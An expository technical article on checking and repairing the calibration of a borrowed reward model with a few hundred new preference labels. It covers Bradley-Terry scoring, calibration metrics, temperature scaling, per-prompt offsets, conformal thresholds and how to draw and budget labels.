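# Calibrating a borrowed reward model after training with a few hundred new preference labels

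## Reward models, preference probabilities and calibration

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people are likely to prefer. Developers use these numbers as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to pick the best of several drafts, and to filter synthetic data. Training a good reward model takes many comparisons between responses, so many teams use one that somebody else trained on data they cannot inspect. A borrowed model may well rank responses sensibly, but its numbers may not yield trustworthy probabilities. A few hundred new human judgements can help determine whether they do.

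### Learning a score from pairs

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. The usual construction adds a small linear layer called the head (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The network turns the prompt and response into a long vector of internal features, and the head computes the score, $r$, as a weighted sum of those features at the last token.

The training data consists of preference labels, each of which records one judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A label of this kind contains no score, so training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and assumes that a judge picks item A over item B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength.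 If the strength is $e^{r}$, this becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The margin is the difference $r(A)-r(B)$. A margin of 2 gives a predicted probability of $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$ that a rater prefers A. A margin of 0 gives 0.50, a margin of 4 gives 0.98, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12.

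The preference probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt leaves them unchanged. A single score therefore can't be read as a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, and pairwise labels can't determine the offset between one prompt's scores and another's.

For each labelled pair, training minimises the loss

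$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

If the model has a margin of 2 in favour of the response the rater chose, the loss on that pair is 0.13; if the rater chose the other response, the loss is 2.13. The size of the gradient with respect to the margin equals the probability the model gave to the response the rater rejected, so confident mistakes dominate the early updates and pairs the model already gets right contribute little. Minimising the average loss is maximum likelihood estimation. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and choices that really follow the Bradley-Terry rule, it would recover the true preference probabilities *for the population that supplied the labels*, which is the whole justification for reading $\sigma(\text{margin})$ as a probability.

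Some reward models predict ratings rather than preference probabilities. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 4 340B Reward* rates responses on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, and its documentation recommends a weighted sum (with weights including 0.74 for one attribute and −0.33 for verbosity) for users who want a single score. A higher sum should still mean a better response, but nothing in this method makes a difference of 2 correspond to an 88% preference probability.

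### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the rater preferred. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it gives responses an 80% chance of being preferred, raters should prefer them about 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on three in ten of the days with a 30% forecast.

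Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, while calibration also depends on its size. Multiplying every score by three leaves accuracy unchanged but raises a predicted probability of 88% to 99.75%.

If a reward model's margin is 4 in one direction or the other on every pair, its stated probability is always 98% for the response it ranks higher. Suppose raters agree with its ordering on 80 of 100 fresh pairs. That accuracy may be useful, but a team that lets the model decide every comparison above 95% will expect two errors per hundred and get twenty. A model can also be calibrated without being useful. If the order of the responses is random, a model that assigns 50% to every pair is calibrated, but its output gives no information about which response raters prefer.

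Calibration and ranking accuracy are also separate in real systems. *Safety-Flag (2026)*, a benchmark of language models as content moderators, found that every general-purpose model it tested was substantially overconfident, and that a single rescaling removed much of the error without changing the ranking of items. Thies and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a test in which the model must pick the best of four responses, and found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy. A high leaderboard position is therefore some evidence of calibration, but hardly enough to justify a 95% threshold.

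### Log loss, Brier score and expected calibration error

Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first response in pair $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the rater did and 0 if not, and let there be $n$ pairs. Log loss is the training loss again, now computed on labels the model has not seen:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

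The Brier score is the mean squared distance between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

For the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

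Here $\text{freq}(B_m)$ is the share of pairs in the bin with $y_i=1$, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average $p_i$. For all three measures lower is better. Applied to the example above, they give:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins of ±4, right on 80 of 100 pairs | 80% | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| The same margins divided by 2.89 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 |
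| Always 50% | none better than chance | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0 |

The overconfident model has a worse log loss than predicting 50% for every pair, even though it is right on four pairs in five. The Brier score penalizes confident errors less because a single pair can add at most 1 to the sum, whereas a wrong answer at 99.9% confidence adds 6.9 to the sum for log loss. With 300 labels, one such pair raises the average log loss by 0.023.

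The last row shows why ECE alone is not enough to choose between models. Log loss and the Brier score are *proper* scoring rules, so their expected score is best when the prediction equals the true probability, and they also reward predictions that distinguish one pair from another. ECE does not reward that distinction, so a constant prediction at the base rate gets a perfect score of zero. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but never uses it to decide a comparison.

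Preference datasets often list the chosen response first, which makes every $y_i$ equal 1 and the observed frequency in every bin 100%. Even the well-calibrated model in the second row would then get an ECE of 0.32. *RewardUQ (2026)*, a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this problem by counting each pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. Counting pairs twice doesn't change the log loss or the Brier score.

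### Three uses for new labels

Temperature scaling divides every margin by the same positive number, the temperature, before the logistic function converts the margin to a probability. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%, but neither changes which response scores higher.

A head refit keeps the network's internal features fixed and estimates new weights for the last layer from the new labels. Because those weights determine how the model ranks responses, a refit can change accuracy as well as calibration, and with few labels it can worsen both.

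A conformal threshold is a cut-off calculated from a separate batch of labelled pairs, the calibration set. It sorts new pairs into those with one clear answer and those where both answers remain possible. If the calibration pairs and the new pairs are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information, the answers that remain include the rater's choice at least as often as the user specified in advance, say 90% of the time.

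### What a borrower can reach

*OPEN-1B (2026)*, which documents an attempt at a fully auditable training run, divides current AI systems into three tiers: closed models available only through an interface, models with public weights but more or less opaque data, and models whose whole training process is public. Reward models can be divided the same way, and a reward model's tier determines which repairs are possible.

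| Access | What the user can obtain | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring service | Scores, hence margins | Fit a temperature or a richer map on the margins; set a conformal threshold |
| Open weights, undisclosed data | Scores and internal features | All of that, and refit the head |
| Open weights and open data | Scores, features and training pairs | All of that, and search the training data for the new comparisons |

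A scoring service returns little information. In NVIDIA's deployment guide for reward models, the user sends a prompt with a response and gets back a few attribute scores, such as helpfulness 1.26 and correctness 0.43. The company's *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward* returns one number. A service can also be withdrawn. NVIDIA has deprecated its hosted *nemotron-4-340b-reward* and tells users to move to another model. A temperature fitted to the old model is then useless because the new model's margins are on a different scale. The team can still use its labelled pairs if it saved the full text of both responses and can score them again.

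Access to a model's weights and knowledge of its data do not always go together. Users who reach the 70B model just mentioned only through a service can still learn that its dataset is HelpSteer2, while many models with public weights have no usable account of their data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that the share of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Their count covers open models of every kind, so the figures for reward models could differ.

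A typical borrower has the model's scores and perhaps its features, does not know what the training pairs were, and can pay for a few hundred new labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight *Skywork-Reward-V2* models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million pairs. A few hundred labels are too few to repeat that training, but they are enough to estimate one or two numbers about how the model behaves on the borrower's own material.

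### Why the model's own probabilities may not hold

The argument for trusting $\sigma(\text{margin})$ applied to the population that supplied the training labels, but a borrower's population is different, usually in several respects. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail (2026)*, a study of how reward models transfer between preference datasets, notes that these datasets can differ at once in their prompts, the sources and style of their responses, the instructions given to annotators and what the annotators value. It found that methods which improve a reward model on its original dataset may still transfer poorly to others.

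**Raters with different preferences.** *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a pool in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. The correct margin for that pool is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ in favour of directness. If only 30% of the borrower's raters like direct answers, the correct margin is −0.85, and changing the temperature cannot change the margin's sign. Another borrowed model may not suit the raters better. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward scores on opinion questions with the answers of demographic groups, and found that the order of the groups, ranked by agreement with the scores, was much the same for every reward model.

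Some of the labels used to train the borrowed model may not have come from people. For Skywork-Reward-V2, humans verified a small set and language models labelled most of the rest, with filters that kept pairs on which an earlier reward model was confident. Labels filtered this way probably contain less disagreement than a new panel of people will show, so a model that fits them well would have score margins too large for that panel.

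**Other prompts and other response generators.** The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models (2025)* warns that scores can become miscalibrated as training moves the language model's responses away from those the reward model learned from. An experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor suggests that changing the generator can matter less than changing the prompts. They fitted two calibration parameters for a judge of mathematical answers, using answers from four language models, and then applied the judge unchanged to answers from a fifth. Its ECE over 25,600 answers was 0.074, about half that of a comparable judge. On problems that the fifth model mostly failed, the judge's average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, while the true rate was 0.17. The judge predicts correctness, not human preference, and their employer built it. The same problem should still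 arise with preferences, because a correction that is right on average for a mixture of easy and hard prompts can be wrong for the hard ones.

Overtraining can make a reward model overconfident. Once the model orders every training pair correctly, it can lower its loss further just by scaling up all its scores. Doubling a margin from 2 to 4 cuts the loss on a correctly ordered pair from 0.13 to 0.02, although the model has learned nothing new about which response is better. The model still orders some unseen pairs wrongly, and the larger margins make its predicted probabilities too extreme. Lambert notes that developers commonly stop after a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, but a borrower often has no record of how many passes a model went through.

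## Deciding what the score has to do

Score margins that are too large make a reward model overconfident. This doesn't matter to a team that samples eight drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, but it is a serious problem for a team that accepts the model's preference whenever its predicted probability is above 95%. Teams should decide how they will use the score before they pay for labels, because pairwise comparisons can't provide the information needed for one common use, applying a single cut-off across many prompts.

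### Picking a response and stating a probability

Choosing the best of $n$ responses to one prompt requires only the order of their scores. For any positive temperature $T$, $r(A)/T > r(B)/T$ exactly when $r(A) > r(B)$, so the same response wins at every temperature. Any strictly increasing function of the score also preserves the winner, however many parameters it has. If a best-of-$n$ system picks badly, the borrower needs a different ordering, which refitting the head can provide.

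Overall agreement with raters can overstate how well a score ranks responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation with reference scores was 0.47 over the whole dataset but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Picking the top-scored response achieved 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Ties also made selection worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values and gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs. A reward model's real-valued scores seldom tie, but the gap between the two correlations could appear with any scorer.

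A temperature does help when the score is used to state a probability, because that probability depends on the size of the margin. For example, a temperature of 2.89 helped the overconfident model with margins of ±4.

### Abstaining on doubtful pairs

When the score difference between two responses is small, a system can send the pair to a person instead of judging it. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a reward model trained on signs of user satisfaction. Keeping only the benchmark pairs with a score difference above 0.2, about half of the total, raised accuracy from just under 80% to 87%.

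The effect of temperature on abstention depends on how the team sets the cut-off. If the system answers whenever the stated probability exceeds 95%, it accepts margins above $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ at a temperature of 1, and above 8.51 at a temperature of 2.89. The model with margins of ±4 would go from answering every pair to answering none. If the team instead raises the cut-off until errors among the accepted pairs in a labelled sample are rare enough, dividing all margins by $T$ also divides the chosen cut-off by $T$, so the system accepts the same pairs.

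### Temperature and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight $b$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses, $\pi$, has moved from the starting distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With every reward divided by $T$, the objective becomes

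$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - bT\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

The factor $1/T$ in front is positive and doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the same $\pi$ maximises both sides. Dividing the reward by $T$ therefore has the same optimum as keeping the reward and replacing $b$ with $bT$. The explicit solution given by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, leads to the same conclusion:

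$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/b},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting $r/T$ in place of $r$ gives the exponent $r/(bT)$.

Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely at the start, whose rewards differ by 0.5. The optimal model gives the better one 99.3% of the time. Dividing the rewards by a temperature of 2.89 lowers this to 85%, the same result as keeping the original rewards and raising $b$ to 0.289. A developer who already tries several values of $b$ therefore has little to gain from fitting a temperature for this purpose.

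The equivalence breaks down when the training algorithm rescales the rewards itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and replaces each reward with its distance from the group's mean, $\mu$, in units of the group's standard deviation, $s$. Dividing by $T$ and adding a constant $c$ gives

$$\frac{(r/T + c) - (\mu/T + c)}{s/T} = \frac{r-\mu}{s},$$

so both changes cancel. *MO-GRPO* (2025) contains this calculation for training with several rewards, and *ViRA* (2026) notes that the scale and the constant can even differ from group to group. With such an algorithm a temperature has no effect at all, and the developer has to change $b$ directly.

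A training run may also stop well before the optimum. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), training is slow when a reward model's scores vary little across a language model's responses, however accurate the reward model is, because the objective is nearly flat. A large temperature shrinks that variation, so it can slow training if the developer leaves the other settings unchanged.

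### Why pairwise labels can't set a cut-off across prompts

Teams that filter synthetic data often want one rule for everything, such as keeping each response that scores above 2.5. Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and define a second reward model by $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) + c(x) - r(x,B) - c(x) = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

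Both models give the same margin between any two responses to the same prompt, and the same probability for every preference label. They therefore fit any set of such labels equally well, whether it contains 300 pairs or 26 million.

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt can change which responses pass a cut-off, even though it leaves the predicted preference probabilities the same. For example, a model might score two responses to one prompt at 3 and 1, and two responses to another prompt at 2 and 0. Both margins are 2, so the predicted probability that the higher-scored response is preferred is 0.88 for each prompt. A cut-off of 2.5 keeps one of the four responses. If both scores for the second prompt rise by 5, the same cut-off keeps three, and the predicted probabilities are still 0.88.

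The Bradley-Terry model can place a fixed set of items on one scale, up to a single shared constant, if comparisons link them all. Preference labels link only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt keeps its own free constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that a dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code gives no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty doesn't need these constants. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ leaves the optimum unchanged, because it multiplies each response's weight by $e^{c(x)/b}$, where $b$ is the KL coefficient, and normalisation removes that factor. A single cut-off across prompts does need the constants, so raters have to judge single responses on an absolute scale, for example from 0 to 4.

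Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on absolute labels of this kind, using 186,000 satisfaction levels that a language model inferred from conversations between users and chatbots. They then pooled 948 responses to different queries, and WildReward was better than several models trained on preference pairs at separating the responses users accepted from those they rejected. But WildReward had an advantage, because the test labels came from the same pipeline as its training labels.

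Even a reward model trained only on pairs may carry some information in its offsets. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, drew 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models. They found that a simple linear model could predict a Bradley-Terry reward model's average score from the prompt alone. For one reward model, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. They speculate that training on many prompts with few responses each pushes a network towards a single scale. But an offset can be predictable and still be unrelated to quality, for instance if a reward model gives lower scores to answers to long prompts.

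### Poolwise

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether these offsets help in practice. They pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores and reported the average human rating of the kept responses. They reported accuracy within prompts separately. The main pool had four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which one annotator rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Keeping a random 30% would give an average rating of 2.83, and keeping the 30% with the highest human ratings would give 3.73.

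They then centred the scores by generating twelve extra responses to each prompt with two small language models, scoring them, and subtracting the mean of those scores from each candidate's score. This shifts all of a prompt's candidates by the same amount, so it doesn't change any best-of-$n$ choice or margin.

| Reward model | Training labels | Kept set's mean rating, raw scores | Change after centring (95% interval) | Kept responses replaced |
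|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 (−0.43 to −0.23) | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 (−0.38 to −0.17) | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 (−0.25 to −0.08) | 38% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 (−0.22 to −0.07) | 28% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 (−0.23 to −0.07) | 31% |
| Mistral-7B model for DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.02) | 23% |

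All six models selected worse responses after centring, and the first model lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. The responses that centring added had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those it removed. Centring led to fewer selections from prompts whose candidates were all good and more from prompts whose candidates were poor. The two models whose selections worsened most were trained on pairs, so their offsets contained useful information even though the training loss didn't require it. ArmoRM and the DPA model had HelpSteer in their training data, which may make their raw scores look better than they are.

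The loss appeared at every retention level from 10% to 70%, and also when two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, were the judges. On a test of instruction following, centring cut the share of kept responses that followed all instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. Results were more mixed on news summaries, where the quality of the selected summaries fell for five models and barely changed for ArmoRM.

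Raw scores are therefore a better default than centred ones, but they can still be misleading. In HelpSteer, about a quarter of the variance in human ratings lies between prompts. In its successor, HelpSteer2, almost none does, yet 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores still lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that all 17 released models they checked on HelpSteer2 gave lower average scores on longer prompts, while the human ratings hardly differed. Fixed cut-offs also transferred poorly to HelpSteer2. A cut-off that kept 30% of responses on one part of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on the other part, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models.

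A borrower might hope to correct the offsets with a few hundred ratings. The most natural correction in *Poolwise* gives separate weights to the two parts of the score,

$$\hat{u} = a + b_W\,(r - m) + b_B\,m,$$

where $\hat{u}$ is the predicted rating and $m$ is the mean score of the prompt's extra responses. Fitted on one group of prompts and tested on another, it changed the kept set's rating by between −0.011 and +0.018 compared with raw scores. The alternatives included a logistic model of the chance that a rating is at least 2, and a correction predicted from the text of the prompt. None gave a clear gain: the best result was +0.024, with an interval from −0.022 to +0.051. A straight-line rescaling of the raw score changed nothing, as the argument about increasing functions predicts.

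There still seems to be room for improvement. Keeping each model's ranking within prompts but choosing the ideal number of responses from each prompt would raise the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48. Perfecting the order within prompts as well would add at most 0.06. The ideal allocation relies on the same single-annotator ratings that measure its success, so some of its gain is noise.

Absolute ratings did help when there were about 21,000 of them and the whole model could be trained on them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models in three versions: with each prompt's correct average rating as a target, with the averages shuffled between prompts, and with only the rating differences within prompts. On new prompts, the larger model with correct averages selected responses rated 0.11 to 0.12 points higher than the other two versions. The version trained only on differences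 had the best within-prompt accuracy, 76.1% against 75.3%, so a team choosing by pair accuracy would have picked a worse filter. It is less clear whether training on better-rated responses produces a better language model. In a preliminary experiment, language models trained on data filtered by raw scores and by centred scores showed no difference.

### Another meaning of "calibrated"

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use "calibrated reward" for a response's rank among responses to the same prompt. It is the probability that the response outscores one drawn at random from the starting language model, with a tie counting as half:

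$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x).$$

Balashankar and colleagues estimate the calibrated reward from 100 sampled responses per prompt, without human labels. A value of 0.9 means that the reward model scores the response above 90% of the alternatives, not that a rater would prefer it 90% of the time. A reward model that reversed every human preference could still produce perfectly "calibrated" rewards in this sense. When they call reward models "typically miscalibrated", they mean that raw scores don't line up with these ranks.

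Changing the temperature doesn't change a response's rank, because no increasing transformation of the scores does. Replacing scores with ranks does change the optimum in reinforcement learning, and on two dialogue tasks it achieved higher win rates than other methods at the same KL divergence. Ranks are not useful for a cut-off across prompts, because ranking removes each prompt's offset even more thoroughly than centring does. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so a cut-off of 0.7 keeps about 30% of the starting model's responses to each prompt, whether they are good or bad.

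### Matching the repair to the use

In the table, an offset is a constant added to every score for a prompt, and the head refit uses pairwise labels only.

| Use | One temperature | Offset for each prompt | Head refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best response to one prompt | No effect | No effect | Can change the choice |
| State a probability for a pair | Changes it | No effect | Can change it |
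| Abstain below a stated probability | Changes the acceptance rate | No effect | Can change which pairs pass |
| Abstain below a margin chosen on labelled pairs | No effect | No effect | Can change which pairs pass |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Same optimum as multiplying $b$ by $T$ | No effect on the optimum | Can change the optimum |
| The same with GRPO's standardised rewards | No effect | No effect | Can change the result |
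| Keep the top 30% across prompts | No effect | Changes the kept set | Changes it, but the labels can't fix the offsets |
| Keep everything above one fixed score | Changes the kept set unless the cut-off changes too | Changes the kept set | Changes it, but the labels can't fix the offsets |

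## Collecting a few hundred labels and dividing them

A team needs pairwise labels to state a probability, abstain on doubtful pairs or refit the head. The resulting correction applies only to pairs like the labelled ones, so how the team chooses pairs matters at least as much as how many it labels.

### Drawing the pairs

A team should start by drawing prompts at random from the intended use, such as last month's user requests. For each prompt, the team samples two responses from the language model whose output the reward model will score, using the production sampling settings. If the reward model will pick the best of eight drafts, the pair should be two drafts chosen at random from eight. If it will compare two systems, each system should supply one response.

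Pairs from a public preference dataset are cheaper than new labels but a poor substitute for them. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model only to score the current language model's responses to the training prompts, so its accuracy on other data may be misleading, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reward model parameters estimated on one language model's responses are inconsistent for a later version of that model, so collecting more of the old pairs never removes the error. A team that keeps training its language model therefore needs to keep collecting new labels.

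The prompts and responses should also postdate the reward model's release where possible, because margins on pairs from its training data can look better than margins on new pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations, and leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Leakage explains at most part of that drop, because the questions are also harder and the models choose among four responses instead of two. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, ruled out memorised labels by using a preference dataset released in November 2023, four months after Llama 2. A linear classifier fitted to Llama 2's internal features on pairs from that dataset reached 78% accuracy on held-out data. A later release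 date is weaker evidence that the prompts are new, since a new dataset can reuse old ones.

Raters should see the two responses in random order. Suppose one rater in ten clicks the first response without reading, and careful raters prefer A to B 80% of the time. With a random order, A wins 77% of comparisons, but if A always comes first, it wins 82%. Randomising stops the careless clicks from favouring one response, though they still add noise that pulls every preference towards 50%.

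The team also has to decide in advance how to handle ties. Some questions have several equally good answers, such as Malik and colleagues' example, "Name a color of the rainbow." Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) also note in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that rating criteria often allow more than one valid interpretation. Suppose raters compare 100 close pairs and call 40 ties, prefer the higher-scored response in 36, and prefer the other in 24. The higher-scored response wins 60% of the time if the team drops the ties, but 56% if each tie counts as half a win. Dropping ties is common in research, but a deployed system can't tell in advance which pairs a rater would call tied, so nobody could identify the pairs to which a guarantee applies. The team can avoid this by asking raters to choose a response in every pair and tick a box when the difference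 is slight. If raters have already recorded ties, the team can flip a coin for each one to give every pair a binary label.

### Pairs chosen by uncertainty

For a head refit, labels are most useful roughly where the model is least certain. If feature differences are the same size, the information in a label is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 at 50% but 0.09 at 90%. For fitting a temperature $T$, the information from a pair with margin $z$ is instead proportional to $z^2p(1-p)$. This is zero when the margin is zero, because such a pair has a predicted probability of 50% at every temperature. The most informative pairs have $z/T \approx 2.4$, or a predicted probability of about 92%.

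A team may want to pick its fitting pairs deliberately, but picking calibration pairs the same way can make coverage miss its target. Suppose 30% of the pairs in use have a margin of 0.5, and raters choose the lower-scored response on 40% of them. The other 70% have a margin of 3, and raters choose the lower-scored response on 20%. A team that wants 90% coverage calibrates only on the close pairs. Its threshold rules out any response that scores more than 0.5 below the other, because this keeps every choice in the calibration set. In use, the threshold keeps both responses for the close pairs but only the higher-scored response for the rest, which raters reject 20% of the time. Coverage is therefore $0.3 + 0.7\times0.8 = 86\%$. With other numbers, the threshold could instead be too cautious.

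Weights can correct this if the team selected pairs at random with known, unequal probabilities. When these probabilities depend only on the prompt and the two responses, selection changes the mix of pairs but not how raters judge a given pair, which is called covariate shift. Weighting each calibration pair by the inverse of its selection probability restores the original mix. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the resulting guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets and new items but not for every kind of item. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) uses similar weights for data logged under a known decision policy. Weighting cannot correct the sample if the team took only the 300 pairs with the smallest margins, because pairs with larger margins had no chance of selection.

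Weighting also reduces precision. If close calls are half the pairs in use but 240 of the 300 calibration pairs, each close pair gets a weight of 0.625 and each of the others 2.5. The effective sample size, by the usual formula $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is then 192. It is simpler to draw the calibration set at random first and then choose the fitting pairs from what is left. Measuring ECE on deliberately chosen pairs requires the same kind of correction, and *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) treats such pairs as shifted data for this reason.

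### How much 300 labels can tell

If a reward model agrees with raters on 72% of 300 independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72\times0.28}{300}} \approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 67% to 77%, so 300 labels can't distinguish a model that is right 72% of the time from one that is right 74% of the time.

Results from pairs that share a prompt are not independent. A team might save effort by collecting three pairs for each of 100 prompts, but a reward model that misjudges one pair on a legal question is more likely to misjudge the other two. With $k$ pairs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of $1+(k-1)\rho$. For three pairs and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4, so the 300 labels are equivalent to about $300/1.4 \approx 214$ independent ones, and the standard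 error rises to 3.1 points.

Labeling several pairs per prompt causes a more basic problem for a conformal threshold than lost precision, because it violates the assumption that the pairs are exchangeable. Pairs from the same prompt resemble each other more than they resemble a pair from a new prompt. The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen pair per prompt in the calibration set, but this reduces 300 labels on 100 prompts to 100 usable labels. It is usually better to collect the 300 labels on 300 different prompts.

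### One label per pair or several

Labels from two raters on the same pair also overlap. How much depends on the reward model's accuracy, $a$, and the probability that two raters agree, $A$. The correlation between the two results is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{1-A}{2a(1-a)}.$$

Two labels on the same pair are correlated in whether they match the reward model's preference. At 72% model accuracy and 80% agreement between raters, this correlation is about 0.50, so two labels on each of 150 pairs give as much information as about 200 independent labels. If raters agree 63% of the time, the correlation is 0.08, and the same 300 labels are equivalent to about 277. A second label on the same pair is more informative when raters often disagree, but a label on a new pair is still better for measuring average accuracy.

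The same holds for choosing between models. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that with a large enough budget, one label on each of many items identifies the better of two binary classifiers more reliably than majority votes on fewer items. They also searched nearly five billion configurations at small sizes and found no exception. Roughly, this is because labelling three times as many items improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, whereas a majority vote of three raters improves it by at most 1.5. The result assumes that each label is more likely right than wrong. It can fail when unlabelled items are expensive or when rater errors systematically favour the worse classifier.

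Repeated labels become valuable when the team wants to know how opinion divides on each item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations fitted to real annotation data and found that comparing accuracy usually worked best with one or very few labels per item, while comparing the whole distribution of responses often needed more than ten. On a toxicity dataset, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 labels, one per comment, while detecting one with a measure of distance between distributions took 1,000, with 120 on each of a handful of comments. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a study of predicting how a panel of raters will vote, found that spreading labels over items beat concentrating them at all 15 budgets tested. On one emotion dataset, the first extra vote on an item lowered the log loss by 0.58 and the second by 0.22.

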